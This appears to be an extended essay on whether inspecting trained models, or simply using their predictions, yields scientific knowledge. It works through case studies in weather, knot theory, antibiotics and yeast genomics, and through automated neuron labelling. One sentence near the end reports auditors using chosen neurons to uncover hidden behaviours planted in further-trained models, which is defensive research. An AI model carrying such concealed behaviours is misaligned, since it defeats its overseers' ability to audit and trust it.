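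Weather forecasting differs because it already had a good explanation in the equations behind physics simulations. GraphCast, also from Google DeepMind, instead learned to forecast from 39 years of past weather. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) reports that it produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat a leading physics simulation on 90% of 1,380 measures. Forecasters can check every forecast against the actual weather within days. But GraphCast's forecasts don't include an explanation of why a storm takes a particular path, and its accuracy in ordinary weather does not show how it would perform in extraordinary conditions.

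In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this on a different learned weather model. When they removed all strong tropical cyclones from the training data, the retrained model could no longer forecast the strongest ones. It did better when they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, because it could learn from similar storms elsewhere. A learned forecast can therefore be safe to use in a new place if the model has trained on similar events elsewhere, but unsafe for a kind of event missing from its training data.

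### Whether opacity matters

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Eamon Duede (2023) argues that scientists need not understand how a model reaches its output if they use that output as a lead and justify the result in some other way. In one of his cases, a network's predictions led mathematicians to a relationship between properties of knots, which they then stated and proved themselves. Their proof holds whether or not anyone understands the network. On this view, a model's opacity becomes a problem when scientists treat the output itself as the evidence.

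Emily Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that people can gain understanding from a model without knowing how it works inside, but that they need evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. She compares a network that recognises skin cancer in photographs with one meant to infer sexual orientation from faces. Medical research already connects the appearance of a mole with cancer, so the first network can add to existing understanding. The second has little comparable support and might be responding to grooming or the way people take their photographs.

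If Sullivan is right, inspecting a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding the world. Researchers could trace every circuit in the face classifier and learn only how it sorts photographs. Duede's argument is a bigger practical problem for microscope AI, because rivals who test their model's outputs can gain equally well-justified knowledge, and may gain it sooner.

People tend to think they understand things better than they do. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett (2024) worry that AI tools that supply fluent answers could make this worse among scientists. They also expect researchers to neglect questions that the tools handle badly, without noticing they are doing so, and to treat the tools as free of any point of view. Their article draws on earlier research in psychology and the social study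 of science. It does not measure how often AI produces these illusions in laboratories.

Duede's argument leaves out this reason to value explanation. A field that tests every output could accumulate correct results while fewer people are able to say what to investigate next. But a neat label on a feature can also give researchers a false sense of understanding, which may be harder to notice because they have looked inside the model.

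### Looking for Newton in an orbit predictor

The argument so far has assumed that an accurate model contains an explanation. *Learning from learning machines* (Pion-Tonachini, Bouchard and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes patterns in data from patterns in the world. Ancient astronomers predicted the planets well by adding more and more circles to their orbits, but learned little about why planets move. Newton's mechanics needed fewer assumptions and remained valid far beyond the planets. A neural network trained on orbits could in principle learn either kind of pattern.

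In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what a network learns from predicting orbits. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a star and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. On systems it had not seen, its R², a measure of fit that equals 1 when predictions are perfect, was above 0.9999.

They then tested how the network handled new tasks with very little data. Many rules fit a handful of examples, so a learner's guesses about other cases show which situations it treats as alike. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should base its guesses on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The researchers made 100 small datasets in which the answer depended only on these quantities, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. The copies often gave similar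 answers for very different physical situations, and different answers for similar ones.

A more direct test asked for the force on each planet. According to Newton, it is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on examples of the true force, then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best matched its answers. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, all nonsensical. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, with no distance in it at all. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time. The formula search therefore worked, and the fault lay in what the network had learned.

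The researchers found something similar in Othello, a board game in which different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. They scored how consistently a network answered for the same board on new tasks, with 1 as a perfect score. A network of the same general type as the orbit predictor scored 0.70 after training on millions of games and 0.71 without that training. Training also lowered its score for telling different boards apart from 0.84 to 0.62. Yet its preferred move was legal about 90% of the time. When they trained another network to reconstruct boards, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. It had learned enough about the board to choose the next move, which was all its original training had rewarded.

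Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, thought the orbit result depended on how Vafa and colleagues had built the network. The earlier team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to discover for itself which positions were close together. It managed this only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions a network could use, and tried to read physical quantities from its internal activity:

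| Past positions available | Fit for the force (R²) | Fit for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A network given a long history of positions described each orbit as an ellipse, as Kepler did, while a network given only two positions had to calculate the force at each moment, which is closer to Newton's approach. The networks with longer histories also made smaller prediction errors, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore have picked a network in which Newton's law was harder to find.

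This makes the first result less discouraging, since ordinary networks can learn something close to the law under the right conditions. But Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equations, and they could look for force because they knew what it was. They say that this kind of search requires knowing what to look for. The search also shows only that a quantity can be read from a network, which, as Vafa and colleagues had pointed out, does not prove that the network uses it.

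Both experiments used small networks and simulated orbits, so we can infer little from them about how often large scientific models contain unknown laws. They do show that a model's accuracy alone is poor evidence that it contains a law to extract. Researchers may also find something true and useful that is not the deepest explanation. Astronomers in 1600 would have learned a great deal from a network that fitted ellipses, but they could not have used it to predict what would happen if a second star came near.

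### From a predictor to a better theory

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) describes Centaur, a language model further trained on more than 10 million choices that people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models did in nearly every experiment.

In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a strategy that might explain the choices. In this strategy, people count the positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. A formal model of the strategy did better than the theories in the original study but worse than Centaur.

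The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the new theory got wrong. Human choices are noisy, so a theory's mistakes may just be random, but if Centaur could predict a choice, the theory had missed something systematic. In many of these cases, people had followed the most reliable expert even though the other product had more positive ratings. The researchers changed the theory so that people weigh both considerations together instead of using one only to break ties. The revised theory fitted the choices about as well as Centaur, and a person can state it in a sentence.

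This is an example of Shmueli's benchmark, and it didn't require looking inside Centaur. The success is limited to one simple experiment, and the revised theory describes how people weigh ratings without showing what happens in their minds. Still, it suggests that a predictor can help people find an explanation whether or not the predictor itself contains one. A programme that only studied models and prohibited any use of their outputs would have to give up this method.

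### Choosing between them

A prediction is usually enough when people can easily check it. If a model proposes 100 enzymes and a laboratory can test them all in a month, researchers can find out later why the successful ones work. The same is true of a mathematical result when a computer can check the proof. But engineers cannot wait thousands of years to see whether a nuclear waste container holds, so they need other reasons to trust a prediction that it will.

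Stable conditions also favour prediction. A model can forecast electricity demand well for years without explaining it, then fail when households replace gas boilers with heat pumps. Retraining can handle gradual change, but an explanation is more useful when the change is sudden or unprecedented, provided the explanation covers what changed.

Associations are enough for forecasting, but anyone who wants to intervene needs to know causes. A hospital can use albumin levels to decide which patients to watch, but not to conclude that giving them albumin will save them. Intervening may not require understanding the mechanism, because a randomised trial can show that a treatment works before anyone knows how. But trials are expensive, and a good explanation helps researchers choose which of a thousand possible treatments to try.

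Whether a short explanation exists is the hardest thing to judge in advance. A funder can start by comparing simple theories with the best predictor available. If the theories do almost as well, a short explanation already exists and inspecting the predictor may add little. A large gap is harder to interpret. In the product experiment, one change to the theory closed the gap, but decades of work on protein structure had not produced a simple rule that came close to the predictor's accuracy. Before paying for a full inspection, the funder could ask researchers to spend a few months studying the cases that the predictor gets right and the theories get wrong, to see how much of the gap they can close.

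## How fast inspecting models yields confirmed knowledge

Researchers who inspect a model often report thousands of features at once, but only a few reveal anything new about the world. To estimate how quickly this work produces insights, a funder has to sort the results into rediscoveries, candidates and confirmed findings.

A rediscovery is a claim that scientists already knew from other evidence. It shows that the method can find real things, but it teaches people nothing new about the world. A candidate is a new claim that nothing outside the model supports yet. Researchers sometimes test a candidate by changing the model's input and watching the prediction change, but this only checks the model against itself. A candidate becomes a confirmed finding when an independent test supports it. Rediscoveries also have independent support, but only new findings should count towards a programme's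 pace.

### A theorem about knots

Mathematicians treat a knot as a closed loop in space and tell knots apart with invariants, which are quantities that stay the same however one bends the loop. Some invariants come from geometry and others from algebra, and few results connected the two. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, looked for a connection as follows:

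1. They trained a neural network to predict a knot's signature, an algebraic invariant, from a large set of geometric ones. The network found a pattern, so there was probably something to discover.
2. They calculated how sharply the prediction changed when each input changed slightly. Three inputs stood out, all describing the geometry close to the knot.
3. They trained another network on those three inputs alone, and it was almost as accurate.
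4. The mathematicians combined the three inputs into a new quantity, the natural slope: slope(K) = Re(λ/μ). Here λ and μ are numbers that describe one curve running along the knot and another running around it, and Re means the real part.
5. They conjectured that the slope is always close to twice the signature σ, with an error limited by the volume of the space around the knot:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁vol(K) + c₂

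For example, one knot in their data has a signature of −8 and a slope of about −18.6, so the gap is 2.6. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls the result of the third step decisive evidence that almost all the information about the signature lies in those three inputs. The conjecture was false, although several large datasets also supported it, and the team later constructed knots that violate it. They then proved a different version, in which the error can also grow when the space around the knot has very narrow parts.

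The proof appeared in November 2021, in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021) credit machine learning with revealing the unexpected relationship that led them to define the slope. People supplied the definition, the counterexamples and the proof. The conjecture fitted the data but was false, so counting it as knowledge because of that fit would have been an error.

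The same project also studied the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, which describe certain symmetries. Mathematicians had suspected for 40 years that each polynomial could be calculated from a particular graph, but the graphs are too large for people to build much intuition about. The team looked at which parts of the graph most influenced a trained network's predictions, which led them to a way of splitting the graph in two. They proved a formula based on one such split and conjectured that every split of this kind works, which would settle the old problem for the main family of cases. Computer checks confirmed the conjecture for about three million graphs, but the team had no proof in 2021. Given what happened to the knot conjecture, it should be counted as a candidate rather than as confirmed knowledge.

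### Eight cases with dates

Biology offers more cases, but few are as clear. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, published online in December 2023, Felix Wong and colleagues looked for parts of molecules that a set of networks associated with killing bacteria. According to *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research*, they tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory, then used the networks to predict the activity of 12,076,365 others. For promising compounds, a search program removed atoms until it found a small fragment that the networks still scored highly. The team tested 283 compounds, and one class defined by such a fragment reduced drug-resistant infections in mice. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* notes that only a few antibiotics from new classes had appeared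 in the previous 40 years. A strict study-only programme could not have done all of this, because the team also used the networks' predictions to choose which compounds to consider.

Three other projects mostly found things that biologists already knew. Simon and Zou trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a language model for protein sequences, and reported in *InterPLM* (2024) up to 2,548 features per layer that matched known concepts such as binding sites. Some features matched no existing label, so they are at best candidates for new knowledge. Researchers at the Arc Institute and the interpretability company Goodfire studied Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, and found features for viral DNA inside bacteria and for the boundaries between parts of genes. In *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* (2025), Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues studied models trained on microscope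 images and found features for cell types and for the effects of switching off particular genes.

Goodfire and the company Prima Mente made a more ambitious claim in January 2026. They had inspected a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood, and found that it relied heavily on the fragments' lengths. A simpler classifier based on those lengths also worked on a separate group of patients. This is encouraging, but blood collection and storage methods can also change fragment lengths, so the finding remains unconfirmed until other laboratories reproduce it.

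The most recent case is *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* (McAnany, Weilert and colleagues, 2026), which introduces PISA, a method for tracing a model's prediction at one position in the genome back to individual letters of DNA.

| Case | Model existed | Finding extracted | Finding tested | Authors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
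| Knot geometry and signature | Missing | By November 2021 | Proof, November 2021 | 14, with 4 on the proof | New, confirmed |
| Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials | Missing | By December 2021 | Proof of one formula, December 2021 | 14 | New formula confirmed, wider claim a candidate |
| Antibiotic class | Missing | By December 2023 | Mice, December 2023 | 21 | New, confirmed |
| Features in a protein model | 2022 | November 2024 | Compared with existing labels | 2 | Mostly rediscoveries |
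| Features in Evo 2 | February 2025 | February 2025 | Compared with existing labels | Dozens | Mostly rediscoveries |
| Features in cell-image models | 2024 for the smaller model | 2025 | Compared with existing labels | 7 | Mostly rediscoveries |
| Alzheimer's blood marker | 2025 | January 2026 | One separate patient group | Missing | New, candidate |
| PISA and DNA packaging | By April 2025 | From April 2025 | Yeast and other data, July 2026 | 8 | Known motifs, new candidates |

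These are publication dates, so they show when a result became public rather than when somebody first noticed it. For the mathematical and antibiotic cases, this hides the delay between training a model and learning something from it. A long gap between dates can also overstate how long inspection takes. More than two years passed between ESM-2 and the features in *InterPLM*, but much of that time may have passed before anyone looked for them.

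The knot theorem, the polynomial formula and the antibiotic class are the only findings in the table that are both new and confirmed. These three appeared in less than five years, or roughly 0.6 a year. They come from prominent projects rather than a random sample, and there are surely other successes. But even if there were ten times as many, the whole field would produce only about six a year, far fewer than the 40 a year that the invented programme in the first section delivered from one laboratory.

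### From a trained model to edited yeast

PISA is the best-documented case of how the time is spent. Cells wrap much of their DNA around small protein spools called nucleosomes. Other proteins have more trouble reaching DNA on a spool, so the spools' positions help determine which genes are active. Biologists find these positions by cutting the exposed DNA with an enzyme called MNase, then sequencing the wrapped fragments that remain.

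McAnany and colleagues trained a network to predict from yeast DNA where these fragments would begin and end. PISA then scored every pair of positions by how much the letter at the first contributed to the prediction at the second. Older methods added up each letter's influence over the whole region, so a letter that raised the signal in one place and lowered it in another could seem unimportant because the two effects cancelled out.

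The scores showed that the network had learned a bias in the data along with the biology. The bias arises because MNase, the enzyme used to collect the data, cuts some sequences more readily than others. *The Effect of Micrococcal Nuclease Digestion on Nucleosome Positioning Data* (Chung, Dunkel and colleagues, 2010) had already shown that this bias strongly distorts maps of nucleosomes, but it was difficult to remove.

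PISA made this possible because a letter that helps to position a spool should affect both ends of the fragment equally, whereas the enzyme's preference affects only the nearby end. For a letter close to the left end, subtracting one score from the other leaves the bias:

bias(i→left) = P(i→left) − P(i→right)

Suppose a letter scores 0.9 for the left end and 0.2 for the right. The shared 0.2 comes from the spool, and the remaining 0.7 from the enzyme. The researchers added up these differences to reconstruct the enzyme's effect, trained a small model to predict it, and used that model to train a corrected one. By their measure, the peak bias fell from 0.87 to 0.03, compared with 0.07 using an existing statistical tool.

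McAnany and colleagues also published how long the computing took, mostly on a single consumer graphics card:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Train the main nucleosome model | 39 minutes |
| Predict nucleosomes across the genome | 23 seconds |
| Score each letter's overall contribution | 34 minutes |
| Calculate PISA scores across the genome | Several days on three data-centre cards |
| Edit the yeast and measure its nucleosomes | Missing |
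| From first preprint to journal publication | 15 months |

Inspecting the model in detail took far more computing than training it. At the published speed of 26 letters a second, one consumer graphics card would need more than three and a half years to cover the human genome's roughly three billion letters. Researchers could use many cards or inspect only part of the genome. When removing the bias, using about 15% of the yeast training regions gave nearly the same result as using all of them.

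Most of the calendar time came later, between the preprint that McAnany and colleagues released in April 2025 and the article's publication in July 2026. According to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), the original manuscript reported one successful experiment in yeast, and a reviewer asked how many others the team had tried. The team then reported three edited strains, and a fourth that they had designed but could not make.

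For the main experiment, a search program looked for up to three DNA changes near a gene called PHO5 that would uncover a protein's binding site. The changes it selected created a binding site for Abf1, a protein known to position nucleosomes. When the researchers made these changes in living yeast, the nucleosome moved aside as predicted. A second design also shifted a nucleosome as predicted, but the experiment on the third did not find the stable nucleosome that the model had predicted. The press release from the Stowers Institute for Medical Research (2026), where most of the team worked, stated without qualification that the predictions worked.

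The yeast experiments also did not confirm the study's most interesting claim. The researchers had simulated inserting a strong positioning sequence at every point in the genome and found 4,498 barriers where its influence seemed to stop. More than half lay within 100 letters of boundaries that other scientists had found by measuring how DNA folds in three dimensions. The corrected model was not trained on those measurements, so the match is good independent evidence that many of the barriers are real.

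A reviewer objected that the result might be circular, because strong positioning sequences would resist the influence of another one. The researchers replied that most barriers were not near a known site for a strong positioning protein. Many instead contained several short runs of the letter A. The researchers say nobody understands how these runs form a boundary. They also did not test in an edited strain whether removing the runs removes the boundary, so the runs' role is unconfirmed. Another reviewer pointed out, and the researchers agreed, that the PHO5 experiment tested the model's predictions more than it tested PISA.

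### Laboratory habits and lucky matches

The two ends of each fragment gave the researchers a way to separate the enzyme's bias from biology, but most datasets have no such symmetry. Donhauser and colleagues found features in their cell-image models for light leaking into the microscope and for dead cells, as well as for cell types. Using the larger model's internal activity, a simple classifier also identified which of 272 batches, or experimental runs, an image came from with 87.8% accuracy.

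For each kind of label, they then counted the individual features that responded selectively to at least one label. At the looser of their two thresholds, 455 features tracked cell types, 141 tracked which gene the experimenters had silenced with one technique, and 77 tracked batches. At the stricter threshold, 11 features still tracked batches but none tracked the silenced genes, so a biologist who relied only on the most selective features would learn more about batches than about those genes. The team reduced the problem by using untreated cells to identify variation common to all the experiments and giving it less weight, but this helps only with variation that appears in the untreated cells.

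A label can also fit a feature by chance. If researchers compare 10,000 features with 100 known concepts, they make a million comparisons. Even a test with a false-match rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 100 false matches. Repeating the test on fresh data removes nearly all of them, since each has a one in 10,000 chance of passing again. But repeating the test won't expose a mislabeled feature that actually tracks the brand of microscope if the fresh images come from the same brand.

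### Features from a network that learned nothing

Even a label that passes on fresh data may describe nothing the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, showed this by applying sparse autoencoders to networks with random parameters. (A transformer is the type of network behind most language models.) They used Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions:

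- the ordinary trained model
- a copy with every parameter replaced by random numbers of similar size
- a copy with the same replacement, except in the parts that turn words into numbers and back
- the model as it was before training began
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each word, so that a word never looked the same twice

The last version was a check on the scoring itself, since nobody should be able to find consistent meanings in it.

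For each version, the researchers trained autoencoders on the model's internal activity and sampled 100 features from each. Another language model wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it. The researchers then marked words in new examples, some where the feature was active and some where it was not, and asked the language model to use the description to tell which markings were correct. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

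In many settings, especially in the larger models, the random networks scored about as well as the trained one. Only the version that received noise stayed near 0.5. Measures of how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed the activity also did not reliably distinguish trained from random networks.

The likely explanation is that text has structure before a network processes it. A random network turns the same word into roughly the same pattern each time, and an autoencoder can find that pattern. The description "active on the word river" is then correct, but it describes the text rather than anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues showed with small artificial examples that random networks could preserve or even strengthen this structure, but they left open which explanation applies to language models.

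They did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words or parts of words. They used entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on each word. A feature active only on "river" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight words has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract things. It stayed lower in the random models. High entropy does not prove that a feature is abstract, because the version that received noise had high entropy throughout.

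Features from trained models may still be useful. The scores separated trained from random networks better in small models, and earlier work on chess models also found much more meaningful structure after training. But a good description score alone cannot establish that a model has learned something. Heap and colleagues therefore call for routine randomised baselines. Researchers would train the same kind of autoencoder on a randomised copy of the model, label and score its features in the same way, and compare the results. If 70% of features pass in the trained model and 60% in the random one, only the 10-point difference is evidence of learning.

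This control roughly doubles the cost of training autoencoders and labelling features, but it costs much less than testing illusory features in a laboratory. It matters most for projects that match features with existing labels, as the three feature studies in the table do. The mathematical and yeast projects have some protection against illusory features because they studied networks that predicted measured or calculated results on new cases, which a random network could not do. But the enzyme case showed that an accurate prediction can still rest on the wrong cause.

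### People who know both fields

Recognising which features are worth testing requires knowledge of the subject. A chemist can see that a fragment belongs to a known antibiotic, and a microscopist can spot a light leak, but an expert on neural networks might take either for a discovery. Donhauser and colleagues brought in specialists to judge their features for this reason. At half an hour per feature, a specialist would need about two years to review the 8,192 features in one of their autoencoders. AI systems can write first descriptions much faster, but someone who knows the subject still has to judge whether an unfamiliar pattern is plausible and what experiment would test it.

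Julia Zeitlinger, who led the PISA project, says the field's persistent gap is between people who build models and people who study biological mechanisms, not a lack of computing power. Training a deep-learning model still takes expertise that most biologists don't have, she says, but she expects the gap to narrow as AI makes programming easier. That change would help biologists build and inspect models, but it would do less for a machine-learning laboratory with plenty of programmers and nobody who knows which facts about yeast are surprising.

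Davies and colleagues solved this problem by working with three leading mathematicians, who already knew which relationships would matter if true. Only a few people in the world could have filled those roles. To get results in 50 fields, a study-only programme would need to find such people in each field and persuade them to spend months on patterns that may yield nothing.

### What published cases leave out

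The published record probably makes inspection look more productive than it is. A team that spends a year examining a model and finds only batch effects has little to publish, and a funder may never hear about it. The failed edit in the PISA project is public only because a reviewer asked about other attempts and the journal published the exchange. Without a count of failures, nobody can calculate how many projects it takes to confirm one finding. A funder could start to fix this by requiring its own teams to register each inspection in advance and report every result.

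The record also has a bias toward undercounting, because companies may keep commercially valuable findings secret and some recent candidates have not yet had time to pass a test. The methods are young, so a rate based on the past five years may be too low for the next five.

A larger uncertainty is whether any of these rates apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The knot networks trained within hours on one graphics processor, and the yeast model trained in less than an hour. These models are much smaller than frontier models, and scientists already know how to measure their inputs and outputs. When PISA highlights a letter of DNA, a biologist can change that letter in a living cell. A feature in a general language model might reflect a fact about chemistry, a common textbook mistake or a habit of people who write about chemistry online. Finding out which could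 take as long as an ordinary research project.

Small models are also cheap to retrain. Davies and colleagues retrained their knot network ten times to check that the same inputs stood out each time, which is a good safeguard against the accidents of training that Breiman described. A laboratory that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on one frontier model cannot afford to train nine more to check a feature.

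## How much of the inspection AI can do, and whether that defeats the purpose

In 2019, Olah thought people could understand a whole network if they were willing to inspect every neuron. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* adds that the description might be as long as the code of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Nobody could do this by hand for a large model. Researchers at Anthropic have extracted roughly 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, according to *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026). A specialist who spent half an hour on each feature would need about 8,500 years of full-time work.

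AI systems can do much of the inspection. But a study-only programme that uses them for this is running AI systems and relying on their output, which seems to be what it was meant to avoid.

### How one model labels another

Automated interpretability usually deals with one unit at a time, either a neuron or a feature from a sparse autoencoder. The basic method has four steps:

1. Run a large body of text through the model and save the passages in which the unit is most active.
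2. Show some of these passages to a language model and ask it for a short description of what activates the unit.
3. Give a language model the description and some new passages, without the unit's activity, and ask it to predict how active the unit will be at each word.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activity and calculate a score.

A common score is the correlation between the two:

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √[Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²]

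Here pᵢ is the predicted activity at word i, aᵢ is the real activity, and p̄ and ā are their averages. A perfect match scores 1, and predictions unrelated to the activity score about 0.

Suppose a neuron's activity on the words "The old general inspected troops" is 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. A model given the description "military words" might predict 10 for both "general" and "troops" and 0 for the rest, which scores 0.79. Given "military ranks", it might predict 10 for "general" alone, which scores 0.97. Both descriptions sound reasonable, but the second predicts the neuron's activity better.

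Nick Cammarata, who had studied InceptionV1 with Olah, started an early project of this kind at OpenAI. In 2023, the project had GPT-4 describe neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) quotes one description, "this neuron activates for military related words". GPT-2 XL, the largest version, has 307,200 neurons, and Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata interpreted only 1.7% of them, or about 5,200.

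Some labelling doesn't need a language model. Another project from 2023 used ordinary software to compress the texts that activated a neuron into a graph of word sequences. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, these graphs matched the neurons' behaviour well in early layers but less well in later ones, where neurons tend to respond to more complex things. The method also worked only on an uncommon type of model.

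Cheap language models now routinely label features. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models, shows a feature from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, labelled "James Haley or names like James+last name". Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, wrote the label, and the feature's page draws on 16,384 passages, or about two million words and parts of words. At an assumed price of a tenth of a cent per label, labelling 34 million features would cost $34,000. Scoring the labels would cost extra because a model has to make predictions for many passages. Even at ten times the assumed price, a large laboratory could easily afford the labelling.

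### From 1.7% to 90%

The results of 2023 could have been poor either because the tools were bad or because neurons really do combine unrelated concepts. Most researchers accepted the second explanation and turned to sparse autoencoders, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes moving beyond single neurons as the consensus.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata now mostly blames the tools. By then he had joined Goodfire and spent months looking at neurons again. One of them, in InceptionV1, had become a standard example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things, because both cat faces and the fronts of cars activated it. Cammarata concluded that it detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activity the other way.

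He thinks most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things started with one idea and expanded to related ones. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think they were unrelated.

The essay and the press coverage give three figures for how many neurons people can interpret:

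| Share | Model | What researchers counted | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL | Neurons, in 2023 | Interpretable by the project's most generous measure |
| About 70% | GPT-2 XL | A random sample of 500 neurons, in 2026 | One main meaning |
| About 90% | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles, in a preliminary audit | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

A pole is one of the two directions, positive or negative, in which a neuron can be active. Another 7% or so of the poles in Qwen3-32B had two related jobs, and Cammarata's team did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

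Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the essay on his blog thezvi, warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The 90% figure comes from a newer model and counts poles instead of whole neurons. Comparing 1.7% with 70% is better because both figures are for GPT-2 XL, which has not changed. That improvement must therefore come from better tools, a looser standard or both. Chance explains little of it, since a sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points.

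Cammarata admits that the standard matters. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Raters who look only at its strongest activity would count one meaning, but those who include the weaker activity might count several. He cautions against treating the percentages as more than a rough guide.

IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and some of its examples still look to him like neurons with several meanings.

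He also doubts that labelling neurons can guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times explains his concern that a neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different when a neuron for socks is also active. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, so nobody could check every pair by hand, let alone larger groups.

Others were more dismissive. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regarded the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, was harsher still: he put the share of what happens inside the best models that anyone understands at under 0.01%. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because someone may know what activates each of a million neurons and still have no idea how they work together to produce an answer.

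### The companion paper

Cammarata promised a technical paper to support the essay, and Goodfire published it on 10 November 2026. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a different model from the one in the audit. They found that most neurons had a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others, though some did combine several.

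They also tested whether weak activity matters. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity at each step increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. This partly answers Nanda, because it makes sense to base a label mainly on strong activity if the model mostly depends on it. But the test measures average performance, and the knowledge a study-only programme needs may be rare. A model could lose all its information about an obscure enzyme without its average error changing noticeably.

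The team then used AI agents to run experiments on the neurons and write descriptions of them. Another model, the judge, used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time. That is encouraging, but random text makes the test fairly easy. If a neuron is active in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the active passages and 5% of the rest, it will find 95 of the 100 but wrongly flag 4,995 others. Fewer than 2% of the passages it flags will be ones that activate the neuron.

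In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activity with activity that a model had simulated from the description. The simulation repaired 73% of the damage that a perfect replacement could repair. The agents also wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion words and word fragments of text. These tests are better evidence than a plausible label because the description has to work on text it wasn't based on.

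All five authors work for Goodfire, which sells tools for inspecting models, so independent evidence is important. Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which they researched in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

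They also found a neuron whose automated label was misleading. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, the neuron adds the name "John" when the model completes facts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The label describes when the neuron is active but doesn't mention John, so even if that description is correct, it leaves out what the neuron does.

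### Agents that run experiments

Labelling is only part of what AI can do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons using either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. These neurons then helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training.

Goodfire sells a more general research agent called Silico. It costs $1,000 a month, according to *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam. This pays for five to ten autonomous experiments a week, or roughly $23 to $46 each. Balsam wants users to supervise the agent as a senior scientist would a hundred graduate students. He also says Goodfire makes little money on the subscription, so the true cost may be higher than the price suggests.

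At that price, one experiment on each of 34 million features would cost between $800 million and $1.6 billion. A single experiment can cover many features, and most features aren't worth testing. Still, labelling all 34 million would cost only an assumed $34,000, so a programme could label every feature but would have to choose which ones to test.

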